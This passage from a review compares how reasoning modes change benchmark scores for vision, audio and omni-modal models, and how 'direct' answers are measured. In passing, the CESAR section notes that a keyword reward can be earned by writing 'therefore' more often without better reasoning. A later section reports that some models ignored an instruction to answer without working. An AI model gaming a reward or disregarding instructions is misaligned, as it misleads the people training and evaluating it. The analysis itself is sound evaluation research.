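The effect of thinking depends heavily on the kind of question. Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report scores for both Qwen3-VL checkpoints at three sizes. Each figure below is the Thinking checkpoint's score minus the Instruct checkpoint's, in points:

| Benchmark | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
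| MMMU (questions from many academic subjects) | +14.0 | +9.2 | +5.6 |
| MathVision (maths with pictures) | +8.5 | +7.0 | +4.6 |
| MathVista (maths with pictures) | +5.6 | +7.9 | +5.7 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | −3.9 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | −4.5 | −3.5 | −1.6 |

The gains on maths and academic questions are mostly smaller than the 9 to 14 points that Selch and colleagues found for inconsistencies in scientific papers. On OCRBench, the Instruct checkpoint scores higher than the Thinking checkpoint at every size, and it generated only 40 to 80 tokens per answer, compared with about 500 for the Thinking checkpoint. On MathVista, the Instruct checkpoint generated around 900 tokens per answer, so its "direct" answers probably included a lot of written working.

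The Instruct and Thinking checkpoints were trained differently, which could account for some of each gap. Huang and colleagues also trained the Instruct models to choose among a direct answer, a description of the image followed by an answer, and full reasoning. On OCRBench, their 4B version mostly chose the two shorter forms and scored 85.6%, slightly above both original checkpoints, with 59 tokens per answer. On MathVista it scored 43.1%, between the Instruct checkpoint's 37.9% and the Thinking checkpoint's 45.8%. The extra training means these scores can't be compared cleanly with the originals, but the OCRBench result shows that a model can read text in images very well without a long chain of thought.

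In a 2026 experiment with pictures of three-dimensional objects built from coloured cubes, thinking raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others, so the mean over thirteen tasks was just 0.9 points higher with thinking on than off. Researchers tested twelve open models, using greedy decoding in both modes and repeating every run five times. Averaged over the models, thinking raised accuracy from 58.8% to 72.6% at judging whether an object would fit in a container, and from 27.1% to 41.0% at counting the different colours. It lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 20.2% at counting the cubes and from 55.8% to 48.4% at counting visible floors.

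The two conditions also differed in their prompts, which broke each task into steps in the thinking condition but were short in the direct condition, so the prompts may account for some of the gains. The researchers allowed only 1,024 thinking tokens, and many thinking traces reached that limit. One of the twelve models, Kimi-VL-A3B, did so badly in thinking mode that excluding it reduces the average loss on counting cubes from 8.9 points to 6.9.

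To test whether the tight limit was responsible, the researchers tried larger ones on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Raising the limit as far as 4,096 tokens did not improve cube counting. The two models' average on that task was 37.4% without thinking, 20.7% with 1,024 tokens and 19.8% with 4,096. Their average at counting colours rose from 49.0% without thinking to 56.7% with 1,024 tokens and 58.6% with 4,096.

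The largest losses from thinking come from Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*. They tested several models on celebrity faces and on pictures of single words, with the same temperature and other sampling settings throughout. One task gives the model a picture and asks it to find the same picture in a two-by-two grid. These are the results for the Instruct and Thinking variants of InternVL3.5:

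| Model and pictures | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, faces | 81.75% | 29.25% |
| 8B, words | 47.00% | 6.25% |
| 14B, faces | 98.50% | 89.25% |
| 14B, words | 71.25% | 44.00% |

The 8B model's score of 6.25% with thinking on is too low to be explained by near-total failure to perceive words. Each picture appears once in every position of the grid, so a model that always named the same corner would score 25%, and one that saw nothing should score about the same. A score far below that suggests that many replies contained no readable answer, perhaps because the model never finished thinking. Counting the unreadable replies would settle this. The 14B model's losses are stronger evidence about perception because its scores stay well above 25%.

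The 14B model's Thinking variant also made one very large gain over the Instruct variant. In this task, the model sees a face with boxes drawn around the eyes, nose and mouth, and has to give the boxes for a second version of the face. When the second version was unaltered, the model's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 49.4% with the Instruct variant and 85.0% with the Thinking variant, but the model could succeed there by copying the coordinates. When the second version was redrawn in a different style, the overlap was 52.3% with the Instruct variant and 11.2% with the Thinking variant.

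### Why thinking helps with some images and not others

One explanation is that thinking helps when the model can put the intermediate steps into words. To decide whether an object fits in a container, it can write down the dimensions of both and compare them. To count colours, it can keep a list. Maths questions suit this kind of working, and so do the single-property rules on Level 2 of VisRes, where thinking helped much more than it did with the photographs on Level 1.

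But a model could also count cubes by writing down the number in each layer, and thinking lowered the score on that task. Listing the number of cubes of each colour is just as easy to describe in words, yet thinking raised the average score only from 0.7% to 1.0%, while people scored 93.3%. Written steps seem to help only if the model has first read the picture correctly. Explaining the gains by whether a task's steps fit into words could also be circular, because it's easy to decide which tasks qualify after seeing which ones improved.

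Another explanation is that the model attends less to the image as it generates more text. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), Tian, Zou and colleagues stopped three reasoning models at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak, losing almost all the gain from reasoning.

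Tian and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, by cause. GPT-5 attributed 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. In many of the misreading cases, the model gave the right answer when the researchers stopped it earlier. This measure is generous, as they acknowledge, because a case counts if the answer was right at any of several stopping points, even by a lucky guess.

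They then measured how much of the model's attention went to the image, and found that the share fell almost to nothing by the end of a long thought. Some fall is inevitable. If a model spread its attention evenly over V image tokens and T text tokens,

share of attention on the image = V / (V + T)

If the model treated every token alike, the share for 1,000 image tokens would be 91% after 100 text tokens and 25% after 3,000. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the image.

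Tian and colleagues provide better evidence. When they inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, average accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. Reminding the model to look at the image also helped, but less. So fading attention to the image probably does some harm, but a 1.5-point effect is too small to explain the 14B InternVL3.5's 27-point loss on words.

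The explanation also doesn't fit the cube-counting results very well. If the harm grew with the length of the text, accuracy should have kept falling as the token limit rose, but almost all of the drop occurred by 1,024 tokens. The explanation better fits the results of a task in which models matched objects to their flat projections. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 55.7% without thinking to 50.5% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 45.4% with 2,048, then stayed level.

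Visual detail may also be lost when the model turns what it sees into text. If it describes a gold cube as "yellow", every later step that relies on that description repeats the mistake. Some details, such as the exact texture of a patch of ceiling, are also very hard to put into words. If this explanation is right, detail can be lost in the first sentence of the reasoning, however short the rest is.

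The coloured-cube experiment offers some support. The researchers read 65 reasoning traces from the best open models and four proprietary ones, and marked the good and bad steps by hand. Of the 44 traces that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the picture. The open models often revisited earlier steps without correcting what they had misread. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a written trace may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

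Other results count against this idea as a full explanation. Thinking lowered the 14B InternVL3.5's score by 27 points on printed words and only 9 on faces, although a printed word is about the easiest thing in an image to turn into text without losing anything and a face is one of the hardest. The models in the cube experiment also couldn't report the number of cubes of each colour even in direct mode. One of them got only 3% right in that mode, although a small classifier could recover the exact numbers from the image data inside the model for 65% of the objects. The model hadn't written any thoughts, so they can't have caused the problem.

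None of the three explanations covers all the results. The best explanation for the gains is that some tasks need steps that can be put into words. Many of the failures happen because the model misreads something early and never corrects it. Fading attention probably causes a smaller loss when the model thinks at length.

### What a direct-mode score can show about perception

A high score in direct mode is good evidence that a model can see the details a question depends on, if the question can't be answered without the picture. The 14B InternVL3.5 found the matching face 98.5% of the time in direct mode, so its lower score with thinking doesn't cast doubt on its ability to match faces.

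A low score is much harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to read the image or failed to work out the answer. Suppose that a model reads everything it needs from the image with probability p, and then works out the answer with probability r. If it fails at either, it guesses among four options. Then

score = pr + (1 − pr)/4 = 1/4 + (3/4)pr

Qwen3-VL 30B scored 28.3% on Level 2 of VisRes in direct mode, which implies that pr is about 0.04. The model could get this score by reading about 4% of the grids correctly and reasoning perfectly about those, or by reading every grid correctly but almost never finding the rule without writing anything down.

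With thinking, the model scores 46.8%, which puts pr at about 0.29, so it must read at least 29% of the grids correctly in that mode. If it reads them equally well in both modes, the direct-mode score understates its perception by a factor of more than six. That is a large assumption, because the two modes are separately trained checkpoints.

Malagurski Törtei and colleagues replaced each photograph with a description such as "3 blue globes", which gives a separate estimate of r. GPT-5 scored 85.0% on Level 2 and 66.0% on Level 3 with the descriptions, compared with 49.8% and 34.4% on the images at high effort. If GPT-5 reasons equally well about text and images, r is 0.80 on Level 2 and 0.55 on Level 3, which puts p at about 0.41 and 0.23. On those figures, GPT-5 misses something it needs in most grids, and thinking longer about the rule won't fix that.

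Small errors in reading each picture can add up over a full puzzle. When the researchers showed GPT-5 a grid and asked about one cell, it named the colour correctly 97.6% of the time and the number of objects 94.2% of the time. A full puzzle has eight visible cells and four options. If the model had to count the objects in all twelve pictures, and its errors were independent, it would get every count right only 49% of the time (0.942 to the twelfth power).

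Near-chance scores also hide differences between models. On Level 2, the 4B and 30B versions of Qwen3-VL are 4 points apart in direct mode and almost 10 points apart with thinking. Single-step questions, such as naming the colour in one cell, are therefore better for comparing models' perception. GPT-5 scored only 49.6% when asked for the orientation of the object in a single cell. That is much stronger evidence of weak perception than a low score on a whole puzzle, because the question requires so little reasoning.

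## Do audio and omni-modal models respond to thinking in the same way?

Up to 2025, audio models generally scored best with little or no reasoning, and their scores fell as the reasoning grew longer. The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents this pattern as the starting point for a new model from the AI company StepFun. The report cites published results for Qwen3-Omni, Step-Audio 2 and Gemini 2.5 as evidence, along with an experiment by Gang Li and colleagues on training a model to answer questions about audio.

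The Qwen3-Omni results are more mixed than that summary suggests. On MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, music and everyday sounds, the Thinking checkpoint scored 75.4%, 2.1 points below the Instruct checkpoint. But it scored 1.2 points higher than Instruct on MMSU, which tests speech understanding, and 3.3 points higher on VoiceBench, a set of spoken requests and questions.

These are paired checkpoints, so training could explain some of each difference. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (Fan, Ren et al., 2025) avoided that problem by testing the same weights both ways. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was given 1,000 MMAU questions and asked either to answer directly or to write out its reasoning first. It scored 68.6% when answering directly and 65.2% with reasoning. The loss was 3.3 points on everyday sounds, 4.8 on music and 2.1 on speech.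 The 65.2% is the model's best score across different limits on reasoning length, which went up to 250 in steps of 25. Accuracy dropped steeply as the reasoning got longer.

### Two explanations for the loss

Fan and colleagues blame a lack of training in how to reason. A model without this training invents details or contradicts itself, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. If each sentence has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake that the model never corrects, the reasoning is free of mistakes 82% of the time after ten sentences but only 36% after fifty. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-Omni described the sound of a military parade with a marching band as "chaotic noise" and concluded that it was an argument turning violent.

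StepFun's explanation is that the models reason about the wrong thing. A model asked why a song sounds sad might cite sad lyrics instead of a minor key and a falling melody. The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* calls this "textual surrogate reasoning" and attributes it to training audio models on examples of reasoning written by text models. If that is right, better reasoning won't help with music or everyday sounds unless it refers to the audio itself, whereas Fan and colleagues' explanation implies that more careful reasoning of any kind should help.

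### What happened after training

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with reinforcement learning and called the result CESAR. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

reward = 5 × correctness + format + consistency + keywords + brevity

The consistency term measures how many words the reasoning shares with the question and the answer. The keywords term rewards signs of structured argument, such as comparisons and words that signal deduction, and technical vocabulary about sound. The brevity term falls steadily as the reasoning gets longer.

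The table compares CESAR with the original model and with Ke-Omni-R, which another team trained from that same original by rewarding only correct answers and proper format. Each row shows results for one set of weights in both modes, as with a hybrid model.

| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.6% | 65.2% | −3.4 |
| Ke-Omni-R | 74.5% | 74.6% | +0.1 |
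| CESAR without the brevity term | 75.0% | 76.5% | +1.5 |
| CESAR | 73.7% | 77.1% | +3.4 |

Training clearly removed the loss, but it's less clear that the special rewards were necessary. Fan and colleagues argue that rewarding only the outcome leaves a model's reasoning poor. However, CESAR scored 11.9 points higher than the original model with reasoning, and Ke-Omni-R had already gained 9.4 of those points with simpler rewards, though it also had some extra music data. A model can also earn the keywords reward by writing "therefore" more often without reasoning any better.

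CESAR's gain from reasoning looks large partly because CESAR has the lowest direct score of the three trained models. The best direct score in the table is only 2.1 points below the best score with reasoning. The comparison also slightly favours reasoning, because Fan and colleagues picked the best length limit using the same questions they used for the final score, and direct mode has no such limit to tune.

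CESAR did best with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or a sentence or two, while Step-Audio-R1 wrote 2,300 to 2,800 tokens in the later stages of its training. StepFun first taught Step-Audio-R1 to reason about maths, code and logic, then repeated a cycle designed to tie its reasoning to sound. In each round, the current model wrote several chains of reasoning for questions that depend on acoustic details such as pitch and rhythm. StepFun trained the model on the chains that mentioned those details, made logical sense and reached the right answer, then used reinforcement learning. For audio questions, the reward was 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for including any reasoning.

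StepFun compares the result with its previous model, Step-Audio 2:

| Benchmark | Step-Audio 2 | Step-Audio-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio (spoken logic problems) | 59.1% | 98.7% |
| Spoken MQA (spoken maths problems) | 88.8% | 95.2% |
| MMSU (understanding speech) | 64.3% | 75.9% |
| Wild Speech (conversation) | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| MMAU (speech, music and everyday sounds) | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| Average | 68.3% | 83.6% |

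Just over half of the rise in the average comes from Big Bench Audio. Its spoken logic problems become ordinary text problems once the model has recognised the words, so reasoning about a transcript works well. On MMAU, the only one of the five benchmarks that includes music and everyday sounds, the score fell by 0.3 points. A model that had become much better at reasoning about words would be expected to show this pattern, so these results are weak evidence that Step-Audio-R1 reasons about sound.

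The two models also differ in their training, and StepFun gives no score for the finished Step-Audio-R1 with thinking off. The closest evidence is a version trained without the 0.2 reward for reasoning. Its reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 during training, and it scored 76.5% on MMAU, compared with 77.7% for the full version. StepFun takes this as proof that longer reasoning helps, but if longer reasoning reliably led to more correct answers, the reward for correctness alone should have kept it long.

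Guan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkOmni*, found a way to add reasoning to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B without training it at all. They ran a text-only reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, alongside it and combined the two models' raw scores for each possible next token:

combined = O(media) + a × [R(text) − O(text)] + b × [O(media) − O(text)]

Here O is the omni-modal model's score with or without the sound and images, and R is the score from the reasoning model, which sees only text. The first bracketed term pushes the reply towards what a reasoning model would write, and the second pushes it towards what the sound and images support. The weights a and b add to 1 and vary from token to token.

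The method added 7.9 points on MathVision, a test of maths with pictures, but only 4.0 on MMAU and about 1.5 on each of two benchmarks that combine sound and vision. Guan and colleagues suggest that the audio and omni-modal questions need less reasoning, and that the reasoning model's training leaned towards maths and science. Still, the gain on MMAU counts against the strongest form of both 2025 explanations, because Qwen2.5-Omni had no new training in how to reason and the reasoning model guiding it had never processed sound. StepFun's worry does hold when a reasoning model has only a written description of the sound, as MMAU accuracy then fell from 71.5% to 59.7%.

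### Mixed results in 2026

*MRMAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can hear damage to a recording, such as echo, missing fragments or heavy compression. Its 8,400 multiple-choice questions cover three tasks: naming the type of damage after hearing a clean copy, saying which of two clips is more or less damaged, and ranking three clips by severity.

Li and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking variants in four model families. Qwen3-Omni improved on every task, while Audio Flamingo 3, Audio Flamingo Next and MiMo-Audio mostly stayed level or got worse. The last column below is derived from the average change that Li and colleagues report across all four families.

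| Task | Random guessing | Qwen3-Omni Instruct | Qwen3-Omni Thinking | Mean change in the other three (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the damage | 25% | 35.3% | 36.6% | −0.8 |
| Compare two clips | 50% | 52.6% | 60.7% | −1.4 |
| Rank three clips | 25% | 25.9% | 32.4% | −3.2 |

Qwen3-Omni's gain of 1.3 points on the first task could easily be chance, even with 3,600 questions. Its gains of 8.1 and 6.5 points on the other two are too large to be chance, but they again come from comparing paired checkpoints. Even with these gains, the model scores far below people. On a sample of 168 questions, audio experts got about 99% right on each task, and listeners without special training got 81% to 94%.

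Thinking may do so little here partly because information about the damage never reaches the part of the model that reasons. Li and colleagues compared the audio tokens for clean and badly damaged clips, and in one older model, SALMONN, the two were nearly identical. Most models' scores also barely changed when they removed the clean copy or replaced it with noise, so those models probably weren't comparing the clips. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking relied on the clean copy more than the others. Many of the other models' scores were also close to random guessing in both modes, as with the photograph puzzles in VisRes Bench, so thinking could not lower them much.

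The same three families did better with thinking in a different test. In *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions*, Olvera, Stamatiadis and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out what someone is doing from 5 to 10 seconds of sound. For instance, running water, cupboard doors and clattering metal might mean that someone is preparing a meal. Their thinking comparison covers the three families and one other model, Audio-Reasoner.

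When the models had to choose one of four activities, thinking raised accuracy by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they had to list the sounds before choosing, the gain was about 0.12. On two tasks where they had to identify both a broad category and a specific activity, it was about 0.05.

Listing the sounds first lowered accuracy for nearly every model that Olvera and colleagues tested, so the 0.12 gain from thinking on the two-step task partly made up for the task being harder. The difference between the two gains means that the extra step lowered these models' accuracy by about 0.09 less with thinking on. An evaluator who wants the highest score might do better to skip the list.

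Together, the two studies suggest that the task matters as much as the model family. A model can write down "water, cupboards, metal" and reason from that list, but a faint compression artefact is much harder to put into words. Similarly, with images, thinking helped most on tasks whose steps could be put into words. Neither Li and colleagues nor Olvera and colleagues state whether the variants in these other families share weights, so their results can't separate the effect of thinking from that of training.

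### How much of a lead could thinking explain?

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, tested 30 omni-modal configurations on 1,000 short videos in Chinese and English. No written question accompanies the video. The model has to notice whether someone in the scene is asking it for help, and then either reply or output a marker for silence. If a reply is needed, another AI model judges whether it uses the right language (L), addresses the right request (I) and gives help that fits the scene (C). Each judgement is 0 or 1, and

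score = L × I × (1 + C) / 2

A reply that understands the request but gives unsuitable help therefore earns half a point. When silence is correct, only silence earns the point.

All 16 proprietary models ran in their default thinking mode, but only 6 of the 14 open ones used thinking. Averaging the published scores within each group gives:

| Group | Models | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary, thinking | 16 | 51.3 |
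| Open, thinking | 6 | 45.3 |
| Open, without thinking | 8 | 14.7 |

The 14 open models average 27.8, so the proprietary models lead by 23.4 points. Some of that lead could come from the difference in modes. Qwen3-Omni's Instruct checkpoint scored 35.7 and its Thinking checkpoint 44.8, a difference of 9.1 points. If each of the eight open models without thinking gained as much, the open average would rise by 8 × 9.1 / 14, or 5.2 points, which is a little over a fifth of the lead.

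The mode matters more when comparing individual models. Qwen3-Omni Instruct is 23.9 points behind the overall leader, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and switching to the Thinking checkpoint would remove 38% of that gap. Instruct is 8.2 points behind Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while Thinking is 0.9 points ahead of it. But a difference in mode can't explain any of the 7.2-point gap between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the best open model, Muse-Spark-Open, because both were run in thinking mode.

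Comparing only the thinking models gives a gap of six points, but this doesn't establish the real gap, because the open models that used thinking also tend to be larger. Four of those six have more than 300 billion parameters, whereas the largest of the other eight open models has 72 billion. Some of those eight also have problems that thinking may not fix. For example, the smaller video-SALMONN 2+ model mostly describes the scene instead of answering, and scores 0.8.

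The 9.1-point difference is an uncertain estimate of the effect of thinking. Xin and colleagues attribute it to explicit reasoning, but it comes from a single pair of checkpoints. The thinking checkpoint scored higher in 14 of the 16 subcategories. By far the largest gain, from 14.5 to 59.7, was in a subcategory that depends on knowing when to stay silent. The scores imply that this subcategory has 62 videos, so it would account for about 2.8 of the 9.1 points.

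Xin and colleagues also used 47 pairs of videos in which a similar request calls for a reply in one scene and silence in the other. Instruct made the same choice in both scenes for 98% of pairs, compared with 85% for Thinking. Reasoning may have helped the model detect when no reply was needed, or Instruct's training may have led it to reply to almost everything.

Xin and colleagues ran the proprietary models only in their default mode, so these results don't show how far those models' scores would fall without thinking. If they also fell by nine points, the proprietary models would still lead the open models, when those too are run without thinking, by about 27 points.

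## Does switching thinking off stop a model from reasoning?

Switching thinking off often doesn't stop a model from reasoning. It removes the labelled block of text before the answer, but the model can still reason in its ordinary reply. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a text-only hybrid model. With thinking off, the model left the thinking block empty and then worked through a competition geometry problem in its reply. Partway through, it wrote "Wait — this is not correct", and it ended with the wrong answer. A second model checked replies that three sizes of Qwen3 wrote with thinking off, and it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them, depending on the model and benchmark. The prompt in the geometry example asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may explain some of this.

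### Three measures of a direct reply

Lei and colleagues tested whether models stop reasoning when the evaluator turns thinking off, and whether they stop when the prompt also tells them to. They argue that neither an empty thinking block nor a short reply shows that a model has stopped, so they measure the text of the reply in three ways:

- The *Empty-Thinking Rate* is the share of replies that contain a readable answer and no other text of substance.
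- *Question–Pre-answer Relevance* is a score for how closely the text before the answer relates to the question. An embedding model turns both into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. A reply with no such text scores 0.
- The *Explicit Inference Rate* is the share of replies in which that text contains at least one step towards the answer, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judges this without seeing which model wrote the reply or whether the answer was right.

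Suppose that a model answers "42 + 79 = ?" four times:

| Reply | Answer only? | Relevance | Inference step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Let me think about this. The answer is 121 | No | Low | No |
| This is a sum of two two-digit numbers. 121 | No | High | No |
| 42 + 80 = 122, and 122 − 1 = 121 | No | High | Yes |

All four replies are correct, but the Empty-Thinking Rate and the Explicit Inference Rate are both 25%. Only the last reply contains any reasoning, and it is among the shortest, so a rule that treats short replies as direct answers would miss it. The relevance score is the least informative of the three measures because it can't distinguish a calculation from a remark about the question. The inference judgements look reliable, since five people agreed with GPT-5.5 an average of 98.8% of the time on a sample of 600 replies.

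Lei and colleagues tested six text models on two benchmarks for each question type. The table gives the Explicit Inference Rate with thinking off (or at its lowest level), both without and with the added instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

| Question type | Thinking off | Thinking off, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
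| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

About three quarters of these replies came from two Qwen3 models, which answered the full benchmarks while the other models answered samples of them. But the result for open-ended questions also held for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended replies with thinking disabled.

The open-ended questions were all maths problems, so the subject could have caused some of the difference between question types. To check this, Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same numerical questions rewritten in all three forms. In one, the model must find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. In the yes/no version, it must say whether 50 is the correct answer. With thinking off, the model reasoned visibly in 37% of yes/no replies, 87% of multiple-choice replies and 90% of open-ended ones. The form of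 the question therefore affects how often the model reasons visibly, although the multiple-choice and open-ended rates were close on these questions.

The strict instruction had a cost. Across the five models that allow thinking to be fully disabled, it raised the share of answer-only replies to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. These averages hide a split between models, which is clearest on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems:

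| Model | Answer-only replies under the strict instruction | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 |

The three models that mostly followed the instruction lost 23 to 49 points, while the two that ignored it lost nothing. A ranking of all five under this instruction would therefore partly reflect which models ignored it.

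Training may explain why hybrid models keep reasoning when thinking is switched off. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on direct answers alone and another on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the first copy scored 53.1% with replies averaging 430 tokens. The mixed copy, run in direct mode, scored 77.4% with replies averaging 2,971 tokens. A hybrid model's direct mode can therefore look much stronger than a dedicated direct model because it is still reasoning. Wang and colleagues also cut direct replies on MATH-500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens without losing accuracy by using more training data for direct answers and a separate first phase for reasoning, among other changes.

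### Requested and forced direct answers

Reasoning in direct replies matters most when an evaluator is measuring how much reasoning helps, because that benefit is the score with reasoning minus the score without it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to get the score without reasoning. For a *requested* direct answer, the prompt asks for the final answer without any working. For a *forced* direct answer, the evaluator writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and lets the model add at most 16 tokens.

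Eight text models with a thinking switch, seven of them from Qwen, had these average scores on GSM8K:

| Condition | Thinking mode | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | Off | 43.1% |
| Requested direct answer | Off | 56.6% |
| Prompt to think step by step | Off | 95.5% |
| Built-in thinking | On | 84.6% |

Three scores could accurately be labelled "thinking disabled": 43.1% with forced answers, 56.6% with requested answers and 95.5% with the step-by-step prompt. The prompt adds 38.9 points over requested answers and 52.4 over forced ones. Built-in thinking scored lower than the prompt, partly because 11.4% of its replies ran out of tokens.

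A little algebra shows where the difference between the two baselines comes from. Let C be a model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, F its accuracy when forced, and w the share of its requested answers that run past 16 tokens. If the long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones and the short answers are as accurate as forced ones, then

requested accuracy = wC + (1 − w)F

gain over requested answers = C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

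A model that always writes out its working when asked not to has w = 1, so reasoning appears to add nothing. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with reasoning off, comes close. On MATH-500, 79% of its requested answers were long, and step-by-step prompting raised its score by 16.0 points over forced answers but only 2.7 over requested ones. With w = 0.79, the formula predicts a gain over requested answers of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points.

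The formula is approximate because a long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. In a sample from GSM8K, 63% of the long answers contained reasoning, and most of the others only added text such as a restatement of the question.

On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% to 100% across 29 open models. If it were the same for every model, the choice of baseline would shrink every gain by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Instead, in about one pair of models in five, switching baselines reversed which model gained more from reasoning. This could affect a lot of earlier work, since 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answer.

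Requested answers also depend on the prompt's wording. All the GSM8K answers ran past 16 tokens when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third still did when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Average accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six wordings tested.

That stability makes the forced answer the better choice for measuring ability without written reasoning, but some models answer differently when someone else starts the reply. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote any working when asked for a direct answer, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. Lei and colleagues also tried starting the reply for the model without the 16-token limit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then left the answer space empty, unclosed or unreadable in about a third of its replies, so formatting failures probably account for some of its lost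 accuracy. Other replies put a calculation in the space meant for the answer.

A requested answer is the better baseline for a company that will use the same request, because it includes any reasoning the company's users would get.

### Computation that leaves no text

A model forced to answer directly can still reason within its layers, so its answer doesn't show what it can do without any reasoning. Every token that enters the model passes through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer combines information from the tokens so far. The model can therefore compare objects, recall facts and do some arithmetic before it writes its first word. Writing down intermediate results lets it do more computation, because each written token goes back in as input for another pass through the layers. The thinking switch affects how much of this text the model writes.

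Qwen4-Max scored 90.2% on 100 GSM8K questions with forced answers, although these problems usually take several steps. It may have worked out the steps internally, or it may have memorised some of the answers, because GSM8K has been public since 2021. The forced score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A model may also reason unseen, because some online services hide its reasoning from the evaluator. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. A one-word reply from such a model is poor evidence that it answered without reasoning. The service's record of reasoning tokens is better evidence, and it showed none for Qwen4-Max.

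Javadov and colleagues faced this problem in their vision-language study. They put two proprietary models in the same non-thinking group as the open models because neither returned an extended reasoning trace, although they had set one of the two, Claude Sonnet 5, to high effort. The two models may still have produced long reasoning text without returning it.

### Direct mode with images

The evidence from multimodal models is thinner, but it points the same way. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, ran three small Qwen3.5 models, all hybrids, on maths and logic problems with pictures:

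| Model | Tokens per problem, direct mode | Tokens per problem, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7,000 | 17,300 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3,200 | 13,600 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,000 | 9,100 |

Some direct replies got stuck in loops, which inflates these averages, and a long reply doesn't necessarily contain reasoning. But Tan and colleagues define direct mode as writing a concise solution and then a final answer, so direct replies are meant to include working. The 2B model scored 44.2% on MathVision in direct mode and 40.1% in thinking mode. This suggests that a shorter solution worked slightly better than a long one that often failed to finish. It doesn't show that reasoning made the model worse at maths, because direct mode doesn't test perception alone.

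In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) looked at what models write as well as how much. They used GPT-4o to label the reasoning in about 15,000 replies from 15 small models, seven of which take images. Depending on the benchmark, models without thinking training corrected themselves in 3% to 15% of replies, compared with 21% to 55% for thinking models. They considered alternatives in 4% to 18% of replies, compared with 22% to 52% for thinking models. Because these models were trained separately, the differences don't measure the effect of switching thinking off in a single model. Still, models without thinking training, including ones that take images, sometimes write the same kinds of reasoning as thinking models.

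Some benchmarks let models classed as non-thinking write out reasoning before they answer. This is a reasonable design, but it means the scores don't measure perception alone. *MMR-Life* (2026), which asks questions about sets of several images, has a category for models "without thinking" but gives every model the same prompt to reason step by step. The category describes how developers trained the models, not whether the models reasoned in their answers. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in streaming video, asks for only the letter of the answer, but its non-reasoning baseline allows 1,024 tokens, partly to accommodate models that write a short justification first.

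Treating "thinking disabled" as "perception only" can make two models with equal perception look very different. Suppose that each reads everything it needs from 80% of the images in a four-option test. One gives only a letter and works out the answer from what it has read 10% of the time. The other writes some working in its ordinary reply and succeeds 60% of the time. If both guess when they fail, the formula from the discussion of image benchmarks gives

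first model: 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 31%

second model: 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 61%

The 30-point gap comes entirely from reasoning, even though both models ran with thinking off.

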